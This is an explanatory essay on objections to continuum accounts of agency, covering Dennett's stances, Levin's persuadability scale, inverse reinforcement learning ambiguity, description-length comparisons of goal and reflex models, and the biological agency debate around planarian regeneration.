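# Objections to continuum accounts of agency: overattribution, observer-dependence and panpsychism

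## What continuum accounts of agency claim

A continuum account of agency holds that agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals, comes in degrees, with no sharp line between agents and everything else. In the versions developed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin, a system's degree of agency depends on how much a goal model helps people predict and control what the system does. A goal model describes the system as pursuing a goal in the light of information about its surroundings. Critics object that these accounts attribute agency to too many things, make it depend on the observer, or imply that everything has some degree of mind.

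On a continuum account, a mechanical clock has little or no agency, a thermostat has slightly more, and a pigeon has a great deal more than either. These differences show in what it takes to change their behaviour. To change what the clock does, someone has to open it and alter the works. With the thermostat, a householder only has to turn the dial, and the device switches the boiler on and off until the room reaches the new temperature, whatever the weather. For the pigeon, Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, imagines getting the bird to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An experimenter could try to read the pigeon's neurons one by one and force the right ones to fire, which Levin doubts anyone now alive will see done, or could train the bird while knowing nothing about its brain.

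### Dennett's three stances

The idea goes back to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three strategies, or stances, that someone playing chess against a computer could use to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many variables for anyone to try it, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, the player ignores the physical details, finds out what each part of the machine or program is for, and assumes that each part does its job. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent with goals and information, and expects it to make whichever move would serve those goals best. Dennett thought that even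 the designers of the best chess programs of 1971 could no longer predict them from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move.

An alarm clock illustrates the difference between the design stance and the physical stance. As Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers*, almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, predicting its behavior would require the physical stance.

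To use the intentional stance, a predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and then expects it to pursue those wants in light of those beliefs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict, without knowing how its brain works or what training it has had, that it will go for the cheese.

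In 1971 Dennett concluded from this only that the choice of stance was a practical matter. Someone playing against the computer would take the intentional stance, someone redesigning it the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance. He called anything that the intentional stance predicts an intentional system, and said explicitly that the label did not mean the thing really had beliefs. Ten years later he made a stronger claim, that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. Continuum accounts need the later claim because it makes usefulness what having beliefs consists in, rather than just a reason for talking in a certain way.

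He also argued that simple and complex believers differ in degree. A thermostat, on this way of talking, can believe that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But an engineer could attach the same device to a water tank or a train, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. If the device is then given an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying the fuel, each addition makes its inner states fit one kind of environment more tightly and others less. Dennett saw no step at which the device suddenly begins to represent the world.

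### From stances to persuadability

Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, applied the argument to biology. Biologists often say that antibodies seek and that cells work out where they are, but insist that they mean it only as a metaphor. Levin and Dennett thought this caution was holding biology back, much as behaviourism had once kept psychologists from explaining what people do by their hopes and plans. Engineers, they said, have had a respectable science of goal-directed mechanisms since the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s. They proposed treating cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". Their reasons were partly practical. According to *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short summary of their case, they expected bioengineers to fail at growing organs for transplant if they micromanaged cells as though assembling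 bricks.

Two years later Levin set out a full framework, the Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, or TAME. Its first tenet is that cognitive capacities form a continuum with no binary categories. Other tenets extend the continuum to more kinds of things. Levin argues that a mature theory has to cover designed and hybrid systems as well as animals with brains. He uses the word "Selves" for systems that pursue goals, and holds that they can change their material and their borders, and can sit inside one another as cells sit inside an animal. He defines intelligence as skill at reaching good regions of any space of possibilities, including possible body shapes or patterns of gene activity.

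Levin's example of cells solving problems in the space of gene activity is the planarian, a flatworm. When experimenters put planarians in barium, which blocks potassium channels, the worms' heads explode, and the worms then grow new heads that barium does not affect. Relatively few genes change their activity in the process. Levin counts this as problem-solving because planarians never encounter barium in nature, though he allows that the cells may be treating it as a more familiar stress.

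Levin places systems on the continuum by their persuadability, meaning the kind of intervention that controls them most efficiently. He marks four points along it. A mechanical clock is at one end, because only rewiring changes it, and that requires knowing a lot about its workings. Next is a simple homeostatic circuit, which holds some quantity near a set value, as a thermostat does. Controlling it requires knowing only how to read and write the set value. A trainer doesn't need even that knowledge to control an animal, because the animal revises its own goals in response to rewards and punishments. Human beings are at the far end, because a rational argument can change their plans and values. Someone who places a system too near the human end may credit a thermostat with hopes and gain nothing by it, while someone who places it too near the clock wastes effort on details the system would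 have handled by itself.

Levin holds that only experiment can show where a system belongs on the continuum. For each way of dealing with the system, the experimenter looks at the ratio of the prediction and control gained to the effort and knowledge put in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a householder wants to keep a room within one degree of 21°C for a day. Overriding the thermostat and working the boiler by hand every ten minutes takes 144 decisions, plus some knowledge of how fast the room loses heat. Turning the dial takes one action. If both methods hold the temperature equally well, the dial gives 144 times as much control per action. Praising the thermostat takes almost no effort but has no effect on the temperature, so its ratio is zero. The thermostat therefore belongs with the homeostatic circuits and no further along the continuum. This calculation counts actions and leaves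 out knowledge. It has to leave something out because the tenet states the ratio in words, without units. The ratio is more reliable for ranking ways of handling one thermostat than for comparing a thermostat with a pigeon.

### Three claims that people run together

A reader of this literature will meet three claims, often in the same paragraph:

- Agency has degrees.
- The usefulness of a goal model settles how much agency a system has.
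- Every system has some agency.

Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others. Another scale that Levin uses, the size of the goals a system can pursue, shows how someone could accept only that agency comes in degrees. A microbe follows a local gradient. A rat plans a little, but cannot concern itself with what will happen in the next town two months from now. Some people devote their lives to the future of the planet. One could treat a system's place on this scale as a fact about how it works inside, whether or not it helps anyone to model the system as having goals, and one could place a rock at zero.

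An account based on usefulness also need not make agency a matter of degree. A strict rule might count a system as an agent only if a goal model predicts its behaviour better than every rival model (a description of the same behaviour without goals). Usefulness would still decide what counts as an agent, but agency would be all or nothing. Such an account also need not count everything as an agent. Dennett considers the lectern he is speaking from. One could say it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett rejects it because everybody already knew that, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit it.

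Someone who claims that every system has some agency could believe that every particle strives to the same degree and that this striving makes no difference to any prediction.

The distinction matters because the main arguments that agency comes in degrees do not show that every system has some. Levin argues that at no point in evolution did parents without true cognition have offspring that suddenly had it, and that no embryo goes instantly from having no preferences to having them. He also argues from hybrids of living tissue and machinery. If he is right, there is no sharp line, but some systems may still have no agency at all, since something can increase gradually from zero.

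Levin's position is hard to pin down. He denies that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold because, he argues, no model of thermos cognition improves on thermodynamics. That is consistent with a scale on which some things have no agency. But in the same paper he writes that a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics, which is much harder to reconcile with such a scale. When an interviewer for Thought Economics suggested that, on his view, cognition came first and life arose as a way of scaling it up, Levin answered by explaining where the idea came from.

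### Four senses of "agent"

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "agent". The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agent. On the minimal concept, an agent is anything that does things rather than just having things happen to it. A rat does something when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw. Hearts and bacteria are agents in this sense, but a species is not, since extinction merely happens to it. The intelligent concept comes from artificial intelligence and covers anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response, including thermostats, robots and virtually all organisms.

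Economists use the rational concept, on which an agent makes choices consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, called utility. If it picks A over B and B over C, for instance, it must also pick A over C. This concept makes no assumptions about the agent's psychology. On the intentional concept, which is the usual one in the philosophy of mind, an agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Okasha holds that a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not an intentional agent, because the correct explanation of its movement is nonpsychological.

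Continuum accounts like Levin's use the intelligent concept to decide which systems belong on the continuum and the intentional concept to describe them. Levin's minimal case of agency is a loop that compares a quantity with its set value and acts on the difference, which is about as simple as an intelligent agent can be. Yet he would also drop the quotation marks from "it knows", because he thinks knowing differs from "knowing" only in how useful it is to model the system as having knowledge. Okasha could agree with every measurement made on a bacterium and still refuse to drop the quotation marks.

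Okasha also distinguishes the thesis that organisms are agents from the advice to treat them as if they were, in order to understand how their behaviour evolved. Dennett's 1981 criterion largely removes this distinction, because for him a believer is just a system that can be reliably and successfully treated as one.

### Agency, cognition and consciousness

In these accounts, agency is the flexible pursuit of goals. Levin defines cognition separately, as the computation between perception and action that lets a system remember, predict and generalise from one case to others. A simple thermostat pursues a goal but has almost no cognition in this sense. Researchers use the term "basal cognition" for learning, memory and problem-solving outside brains. Scientific American reports that Levin thinks clumps of cells differ from brains in degree, not in kind.

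Consciousness is different again, since it concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system. In 1971 Dennett said that people can treat a chess computer as an intentional system without settling whether it is conscious. He and Levin kept to this in their essay on cells, and *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post about the essay, notes that they were careful not to call simple systems conscious. Levin's TAME paper also mostly leaves consciousness aside, although he ties sentience to goal-directed activity at the end. So it takes a separate argument to get from the claim that a cell is an agent to the claim that it feels something.

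### The charges, and an order for checking them

The overattribution objection is that if a system counts as an agent whenever a goal model of it is of some use, too many things count as agents and the word becomes much less informative. The observer-dependence objection is that a goal model is useful to somebody with certain tools and aims, so a system's agency could change while the system itself stays the same. The panpsychism objection is that a scale of mind with no lower limit attributes some mentality to every physical thing. The first two objections apply to measuring agency by usefulness, and the third applies to the claim that every system has some agency. Someone who claims only that agency has degrees avoids all three, but must instead answer threshold accounts, on which a system must meet set conditions before it has any agency at all.

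When someone reports that a plant has decided something, the easiest check is whether a rival model, such as a fixed reflex, predicts the behaviour equally well. If it does, there is no case for the goal model yet. If the goal model predicts better, the next questions are whether it still adds anything once biologists know the mechanism, and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. The verdict may also depend on the frame, meaning the choices somebody made before the assessment began: where the system's boundary lies, which variables to track, which goals to consider, and what counts as adapting. An observer with better instruments or other purposes may also reach a different verdict, so a useful check is whether some fact about the system stays the same when the observer changes, such as how far a goal model shortens a full description of its behaviour. A reader who holds a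 threshold account will also want to know whether the plant meets the conditions. The question of mind can wait until last, since a plant that a simple reflex model explains gives no support to panpsychism.

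## Testing a goal description against a simpler rival

The easiest way to make something look like an agent is to watch what it does and then say it wanted to do that. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. If that description were enough to make the lectern an intentional system, everything would count as an intentional system.

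Dennett's complaint that someone had picked the lectern's beliefs and desires to suit the result is reasonable because his strategy has rules for attributing them. A predictor assumes that a system believes the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. The predictor also starts with a short list of standard desires, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Any more unusual belief or desire needs its own explanation. If a man falsely believes that the bank is shut, some true belief should help explain the mistake, such as that a usually reliable friend told him so. The lectern has had no experience from which it could learn where the centre of the civilised world is, and nobody can explain why it would care.

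Lightning is a harder case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, so the way to protect an underground water pump is to make another path more obvious. The advice is practical, and Dennett allows that even in the most doubtful cases the strategy works "at least a little bit". A rule that granted agency wherever a goal model had some use would therefore count lightning as an agent. But the description "current mostly takes the easiest path to ground" leads to the same advice, is at least as short, and mentions no wants or tricks. To exclude lightning, the rule has to compare the goal model with descriptions like this one.

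### How many goals fit one behaviour

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to get machines to infer what people want from how they behave, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. A policy picks an action for every situation, and a reward function assigns a number to every action available in each situation. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, and the inverse problem is to find the reward function given a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The key difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that this set is large.

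The set of reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour always includes the function that gives zero for everything. Under that function every policy collects a total of zero, so all policies are optimal. A pigeon that finds every seed and a pigeon that walks in circles do equally well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions silly, but they fit the behaviour.

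Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it pursued a goal, even a broken thermostat. Their most extreme example is a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. They argue that distinguishing such goals from meaningful ones requires a principle that the behaviour itself does not supply.

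Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, under which every policy does equally well. But it assumes that the behaviour is optimal, and real creatures make mistakes. Researchers have since tried other models of how behaviour follows from reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, for each model in common use, how much ambiguity about the reward remains and how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inference goes wrong.

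Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming any such model. They described a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns the reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer has to infer both from the policy. Suppose a man loses every game of chess he plays. He may want to win and be bad at it, want to lose and be good at it, or want nothing and move the pieces from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. An observer who assumes no such model therefore can't rule out any reward by watching what a person does.

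One might expect simplicity to help, since a planner made to order sounds contrived. Their main result is that it does not. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, and they show that these contrived pairs are close to the simplest possible:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that always returns the observed policy;
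- a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the best-paid action at each moment;
- the negative of that last reward, with a planner that takes the worst-paid action.

Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each contrived pair is the policy plus a few short instructions, so it is nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, because it also has to state the size of every bias. For instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers change what they will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

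The argument about reversed goals does not need the conjecture. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner's use of it leaves the policy unchanged and adds a few symbols to the program. Describing a chess player as wanting to lose is then about as simple as describing the same player as wanting to win. All of this assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a perverse one could express the true planner and reward in a single symbol, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

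The pairs on the list do less to support the charge that agency is attributed too easily than they seem to. The zero reward just attaches a goal to a habit. A reward for whatever the person does is like the lectern's supposed desire for exactly what happens. We could delete either goal without losing any predictions. The two chess players differ because each has a goal that helps explain the moves. An observer might have good evidence that the man is pursuing something and still be unable to tell whether he is trying to win or lose.

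Dennett's strategy would settle this by assuming perfect rationality and weakening that assumption only where the behaviour requires it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because it concerns what is reasonable and nobody can deduce it from observations alone. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes.

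### Why a thermos has no goal

Defenders of continuum accounts reply to the charge of overattribution that a goal model must not only fit the behaviour but also do better than descriptions that leave goals out. Levin's thermos, which keeps soup hot and lemonade cold, fails this test because thermodynamics already explains what it does, and treating it as if it knew which to do would not help anyone build a better thermos.

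A simple law of heat flow predicts the flask's behaviour better than a goal does. Heat passes through the wall at a rate roughly proportional to the difference in temperature between the drink and the room. Suppose that a flask loses a tenth of that difference every hour and stands in a room at 20°C. Soup at 80°C starts 60 degrees above the room and after an hour is 54 degrees above it, at 74°C. Lemonade at 5°C starts 15 degrees below the room and after an hour is 13.5 degrees below it, at 6.5°C. The same law and constant cover both drinks. The goal model needs a goal for soup, another for lemonade and some way for the flask to tell them apart, and it still can't predict temperatures without the same constant. It also suggests that a flask trying to keep soup hot would work harder when its owner carried it out into the snow, but the flask does not, and the soup cools faster.

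Levin contrasts the thermos with a living mouse at the top of a hill. Newton's laws are enough to predict where a ball would go from there, but to predict where the mouse will go, people need a model of how it finds its way and what it wants.

### Counting the bits

For a thermos, it is obvious which description is better. In closer cases, it helps to compare description lengths. A description length is the number of bits needed to state a model and then record the data using that model. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin before each trial to decide whether to put food at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. Over 100 trials, an animal turns towards the food 90 times. Someone who already knows where the food was on each trial wants to record which way the animal turned.

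Without a model, each turn takes one bit, as a coin flip would, so the record of 100 turns takes 100 bits. With a model, an event of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so likely events take fewer bits than unlikely ones. The goal model here is "it goes to the food, nine times in ten". A turn towards the food then takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and a turn away takes −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. Ninety turns towards the food and ten away take about 47 bits. Assuming that stating the goal model takes another 20 bits, the total is about 67 bits, 33 fewer than without a model.

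The obvious rival is the habit "it turns left". The food is on the left only about half the time, so the animal turns left about half the time, and the habit predicts its turns no better than a coin flip. If the habit takes 10 bits to state, the total is 110 bits.

Now suppose the experimenter always puts the food on the left, and the animal again reaches it 90 times. The habit description "it turns left nine times in ten" gives every turn the same probability as the goal model does, so the record again takes 47 bits. But the habit description is shorter because it doesn't mention food, so its total is 57 bits, compared with 67 for the goal model.

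| Description | Bits when the food side is random | Bits when the food is always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 100 | 100 |
| "It turns left" | 110 | 57 |
| "It goes to the food" | 67 | 67 |

Both records could come from the same animal. When the food never moves, going to the food and turning left are the same behaviour. So if the goal model loses to the simpler one, the experiment has given no evidence of a goal, though the animal may still have one.

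The assumed description lengths matter more when the food is always on the left than when its side is random. When it is always on the left, the whole difference between the goal model and the habit comes from those lengths, and the two would tie in a language where "goes to the food" was as short as "turns left". When the side is random, the goal model beats coin flips as long as stating it takes no more than 53 bits.

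The amount of data matters too. At 90 per cent success, the goal model saves about 0.53 bits per trial, so it takes 38 trials to offset the 20 bits needed to state it. An observer who stopped after 20 trials and 18 successes would need 29 bits to describe the results with the goal model and 20 without it. Success also has to be fairly common. This goal model predicts success nine times in ten, and over 100 trials the animal has to reach the food at least 80 times before the model gives a shorter description than coin flips do.

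### Barriers and moved targets

A reflex is a stronger rival than a fixed habit. The animal might simply turn towards whichever side smells more strongly of food. The smell is stronger on the side with the food, so the reflex model predicts the same turn as the goal model on every trial. The two models also take about as many words to state, so neither accuracy nor simplicity favours one over the other, and more trials in the same maze would not change that. Microbes that follow local gradients raise the same problem, since a microbe climbing a sugar gradient moves just as it would if its goal were to reach the sugar.

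Morgan's Canon is a traditional rule in the study of animal behaviour that scientists should not credit an animal with higher mental powers when lower ones would explain what it does. When a reflex model and a goal model explain the behaviour equally well, the rule favours the reflex. Levin rejects the rule and denies that it makes theories more parsimonious in any useful way. Experimenters can often avoid this argument by finding a situation in which the two models predict different behaviour.

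A barrier can create a case where the reflex and the goal model predict different behaviour. Levin gives the example of a dog separated from its goal by a fence, where the dog has to move further from the goal for a while to get round. For the animal in the maze, the experimenter could put a U-shaped screen of wire mesh in front of the food, which would let the smell through but block the animal. The reflex model predicts that the animal will push against the mesh where the smell is strongest. The goal model, combined with the layout that the animal can see, predicts that it will back out and go round.

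Suppose the animal goes round the mesh in 18 of 20 trials, and each model still assigns a 90 per cent probability to the response it predicts, as it did in the maze. Recording these trials takes about 9 bits with the goal model and about 60 with the reflex model, a difference of 51 bits, whereas the first hundred trials produced no difference. If the animal had stayed at the mesh in 18 trials, the two figures would be swapped.

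The 20 bits allowed for the goal model were enough in the maze, where going to the food took no planning. With a screen in the way, the model must also include a method for finding a route. If the method takes another 30 bits to state, the goal model is still 21 bits ahead.

Moving the food is a good test against fixed routes, because an animal that has only learned a series of turns will go to the old place. But moving the food alone doesn't distinguish the goal model from the smell reflex, because the smell moves too. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to separate the food from its smell, for instance by letting the animal watch the food go into a sealed box on the right while the left arm still smells of it. The reflex then predicts a left turn, while the goal model predicts a right turn, provided that the animal can use what it saw.

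These tests work because goals combine with new knowledge of the world to guide behaviour in a way that habits do not. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that this combining may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Goals also combine with one another, as when someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury sets out to do both. So an animal that seeks food and avoids water should pick a dry detour the first time it needs one, without training on detours. Levin looks for two similar marks, plasticity (reaching the same goal from different starting points) and persistence (reaching it despite disturbances).

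A supporter of the goal model could try to explain away a failure. If the animal stays at the mesh, perhaps it wants the food but believes the mesh will give way. Dennett's rules allow this only if the supporter can explain how the animal acquired the false belief, and the extra belief also makes the model longer. Without that explanation, the supporter has chosen the belief to fit the result, as with the lectern.

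Changing the surroundings can also narrow down which goal a system has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices varied, so that they favour better actions without always taking the best one. The behaviour of such agents in sufficiently different environments fixes the reward function up to a constant. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's view that watching someone in more environments need not settle what the person wants, because the result depends on knowing how the agent turns rewards into choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume.

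### Whether the choice of rivals brings the problem back

Comparing a goal description with simpler rivals answers the overattribution charge in its simplest form. Every behaviour still fits some goal, but it no longer follows that everything is an agent, because simpler descriptions work better for the lectern and the thermos. A critic can still object that the result depends on which rivals somebody thought to include.

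Suppose the critic proposes a longer reflex: "go towards the smell, and at a wall, follow the wall until the way is clear". This also gets the animal round the screen. If the extra clause takes 15 bits, the new reflex is shorter than the goal model, which needs 30 bits for route-finding. The goal model beat the original reflex but loses to this one. The experimenter can then build a screen where following the wall leads into a visible dead end, and the critic can add another clause to deal with that.

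This process can still produce a result, because each new kind of obstacle adds a clause to the reflex model, while the goal model stays the same length as long as the animal keeps finding its way. On these figures, a second clause makes the two models equally long, and a third makes the reflex model longer. If an animal copes with many unfamiliar obstacles, the goal model therefore gains an advantage that is hard to reverse.

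A goal model's lead is still provisional, because adding a new rival on the same data can turn its win into a loss but never a loss into a win. Researchers can check only that the goal model beats the rivals they have tried, not every possible one. A biologist who reports that a plant has decided something should therefore say which simpler descriptions failed. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares a researcher who judges agency from behaviour to a field biologist, who may watch and interact with an unfamiliar creature but cannot analyse it by its internal structure. Wong's stricter version of the behavioural question is whether the behaviour makes sense only if the system is an agent, and a researcher can answer that only relative to the alternatives tried so far.

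The critic can also raise a more basic objection. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so even a goal model that has beaten all its other rivals can be rewritten as a program that does the same calculation without the words "goal" and "reward". This program makes the same predictions and is no longer than the original. If it counts as a rival, no goal model can do better than tie, and even human beings fail the test.

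The natural answer is that the program still has a goal after the words are deleted, because it still stores a target, works out what each action would lead to, and picks the action that leads to the target. I think this answers the relabelling trick, but anyone who gives this answer also concedes something.

Counting bits shows which structure best describes the behaviour, but calling that structure the pursuit of a goal needs a separate defence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be considered an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The relabelling argument alone does not support that conclusion. Two people who agree on the rivals, the data and the language for stating models will count the same number of bits, and Dennett's later work on real patterns treats that kind of saving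 in bits as a fact about the system.

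## Whether goal models add anything to known mechanisms

In the maze, the experimenter knew only what the animal did, so every rival to the goal model was another description of its behaviour. Biologists often also know what happens inside an organism, and then the rival is a description of the mechanism. When someone cuts a finger, we can say that the skin is trying to close the wound. Physiologists can also describe how signalling molecules, with feedback between them, take the tissue through clotting, inflammation, the growth of new cells and remodelling. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) use wound healing to argue that talk of trying adds nothing to the description of the mechanism.

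### What DiFrisco and Gawne attack

DiFrisco and Gawne reject the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They attribute this claim mainly to a 2022 paper by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh. They accept that organisms tend towards some outcomes and away from others, but argue that mechanisms explain how an organism does this and natural selection explains why it has those mechanisms. People, and perhaps a few other animals, can also form mental pictures of goals, and people can invent new ones, such as winning at a sport. Once biologists have explained all this, DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing left for agency to explain in yeast or ferns.

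DiFrisco and Gawne discuss the bacterium *E. coli*, which can live on either glucose or lactose. When lactose is present and glucose is scarce, two proteins that respond to the sugars switch on a cluster of genes for digesting lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to call the cell multistable rather than say that it has decided to eat lactose. A multistable system has more than one stable state, and conditions determine which one it settles into. Natural selection probably explains why glucose takes priority. They add that a heated layer of liquid is also multistable, because it can settle into different patterns of circulation. Anyone who takes the bacterium's switch as a sign of agency would have to explain why the liquid is not an agent.

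Sultan, Moczek and Walsh argued that mechanisms alone cannot explain why the same part of an organism behaves differently in different contexts. DiFrisco and Gawne reply with the example of stem cells, which turn into different kinds of cell depending on signals from the surrounding tissue. A biologist can explain this by including the signals in the mechanism. Behaviour that works against reproduction, such as insects laying their eggs on car bonnets, seems harder to explain this way, because natural selection would not have favoured it. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that the insects are using an evolved mechanism for finding water, which misleads them now that other surfaces resemble water.

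They also say what would change their minds. Defenders of agency would have to show that agency sometimes leads to different goals from those that natural selection explains, and to different predictions. They would have to link each goal to something detectable in the organism other than the outcome. Otherwise, if a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, nothing rules out that dying was its goal. They would also have to show concretely what the idea does for biological research that existing explanations do not do better. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes a similar standard, explanatory indispensability, as one of two tests for a scientific concept of agency. Levin sets a lower standard, asking only that a goal model be the most efficient way to predict and control a system.

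DiFrisco and Gawne also object to continuum accounts directly. They point out that flight evolved gradually, but saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could already fly a little does not help. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that every ancestor must have had some agency because agency evolved gradually, but it does not show that agency lacks degrees. An early bird that could only flutter between branches would have flown less well than a swift, even though its remote ancestors could not fly at all.

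### Ball's reply

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is too broad. Some defenders of agency do place it beyond mechanism or natural selection, he says, but others, including himself, do not. He thinks agency arises from molecules, development and evolution and is still a real property of organisms. Melting is also real, although it consists of heat overcoming the bonds between water molecules. Photosynthesis is the name for what the absorption of light and the transfer of electrons add up to, so no one asks what it explains beyond those steps. Ball likewise regards agency as something for mechanisms to explain, so he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error when they treat it as a competing explanation.

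The complaint about the target is partly fair. DiFrisco and Gawne say which version of agency they mean and list others they set aside, including the one from artificial intelligence that covers thermostats. The version they criticize also has supporters. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, for instance, blames the spread of mechanistic thinking since the 17th century for the loss of the obvious experience that living things are active by themselves. But DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that agency in general is not an empirically meaningful property, which does not follow from refuting one version. They also include Levin's definition of agency among their examples of self-determination. That definition concerns which models work best for predicting and controlling a system, and someone could accept it while believing that mechanisms explain everything the system does.

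Ball's argument about natural selection is stronger. Selection explains why foxes chase hares and why hares run away, but it does not predict which way a particular hare will turn, or whether a hungry fox with young to look after will bother to chase it. Those things depend on the terrain, how tired the animals are and what has happened to them before. Ball says that evolution gives organisms their goals but does not explain how the goals work, just as nobody would explain vision by natural selection without mentioning optics.

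This counts against the claim that goal-directedness is nothing but adaptation. It is a weaker objection to the rest of DiFrisco and Gawne's case, because physiologists and neuroscientists already study the details that Ball lists, and they study them as mechanisms. Ball would like a theory of agency to show how an animal combines all these factors and settles conflicts between its goals, but he presents this only as a possible aim. In an earlier review for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), he admitted that people often call agency "emergent" in a vague way because they lack widely used tools and concepts for describing it. Going by his comparison with melting, those tools would have to let biologists measure agency without knowing the underlying mechanisms, as a thermometer lets anyone find the temperature at which ice melts without knowing anything about molecules. Biologists have no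 comparable way to measure agency.

Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (July 2026) found the two sides still disagreeing strongly. Sultan said that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood her group, and that widespread agency is a testable hypothesis that implies neither conscious desire nor intention. DiFrisco still thought that nobody could test whether organisms devise their own goals, except in organisms that can report their mental states. Okasha suspected that "agency" is often just a fancy word for plasticity, the ability to vary one's responses.

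One of the essay's own examples fits Okasha's suspicion. When animals take to a new food, they can change the selection pressures on their own population, a process biologists call behavioural drive. Quanta Magazine presents this as a sign that evolutionary theory already includes agency. But if biologists already have a concept for it, calling it "agency" adds no new predictions. Henry Potter, who has argued with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell that agency needs a proper scientific theory, told the magazine that the way forward is to develop empirical indicators for its different dimensions. The essay, although sympathetic to agency, concedes that no theory able to support a research programme really exists yet.

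### Flatworms with two heads

TAME makes more specific claims of practical gain, so it is easier to test. Levin writes that viewing growing tissue as a collective intelligence with goals "led to the discovery" that experimenters can reprogram how many heads a planarian grows. A goal model could have contributed to such a result by predicting it, suggesting the experiment, or only redescribing the result afterwards.

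A piece cut from the middle of a planarian normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. Even before the cut, dyes reveal a pattern of voltages across the worm's cell membranes, with a weaker voltage at the end that should make a head. According to Levin, experimenters can give a one-headed worm this weaker voltage at both ends by using drugs or gene silencing to alter the channels that carry charged particles through the membranes. The worm still looks normal, but when they cut it, it grows back with two heads. If they cut it again in plain water, the pieces keep growing two heads over several rounds, though nobody has changed their genes. A different bioelectric treatment restores the one-headed form.

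Levin asked whether the worm's regrowth might work like a thermostat, with a stored target that someone could change without rewiring it. This model predicts that a brief treatment can have a lasting effect. A model on which the genes fix the worm's shape predicts that the pieces will go back to growing one head once the treatment stops. Suppose 18 of 20 pieces grow two heads after it has stopped. On the same assumptions as for the mesh screen, the stored-target model scores 51 bits better than the fixed-shape model.

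But multistability predicts the same results as a stored target. If an electrical circuit has two stable states, a brief push can move it from one to the other, where it stays until something pushes it back. Levin himself describes the worm's pattern memories as stable states of a bioelectric circuit, so multistability explains the results from the 20 pieces equally well. The idea of a stored target also doesn't specify which channels to alter. An experimenter has to know something about the tissue's electricity to choose them.

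The experiment meets one of DiFrisco and Gawne's demands, because experimenters can detect the altered voltage pattern before the second head grows. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that the pattern is part of the mechanism, and that the two-headed worm, like the insect on the car bonnet, is a case of an evolved mechanism misfiring under new conditions. But if the pattern is the target, attributing a target to the tissue is no longer circular.

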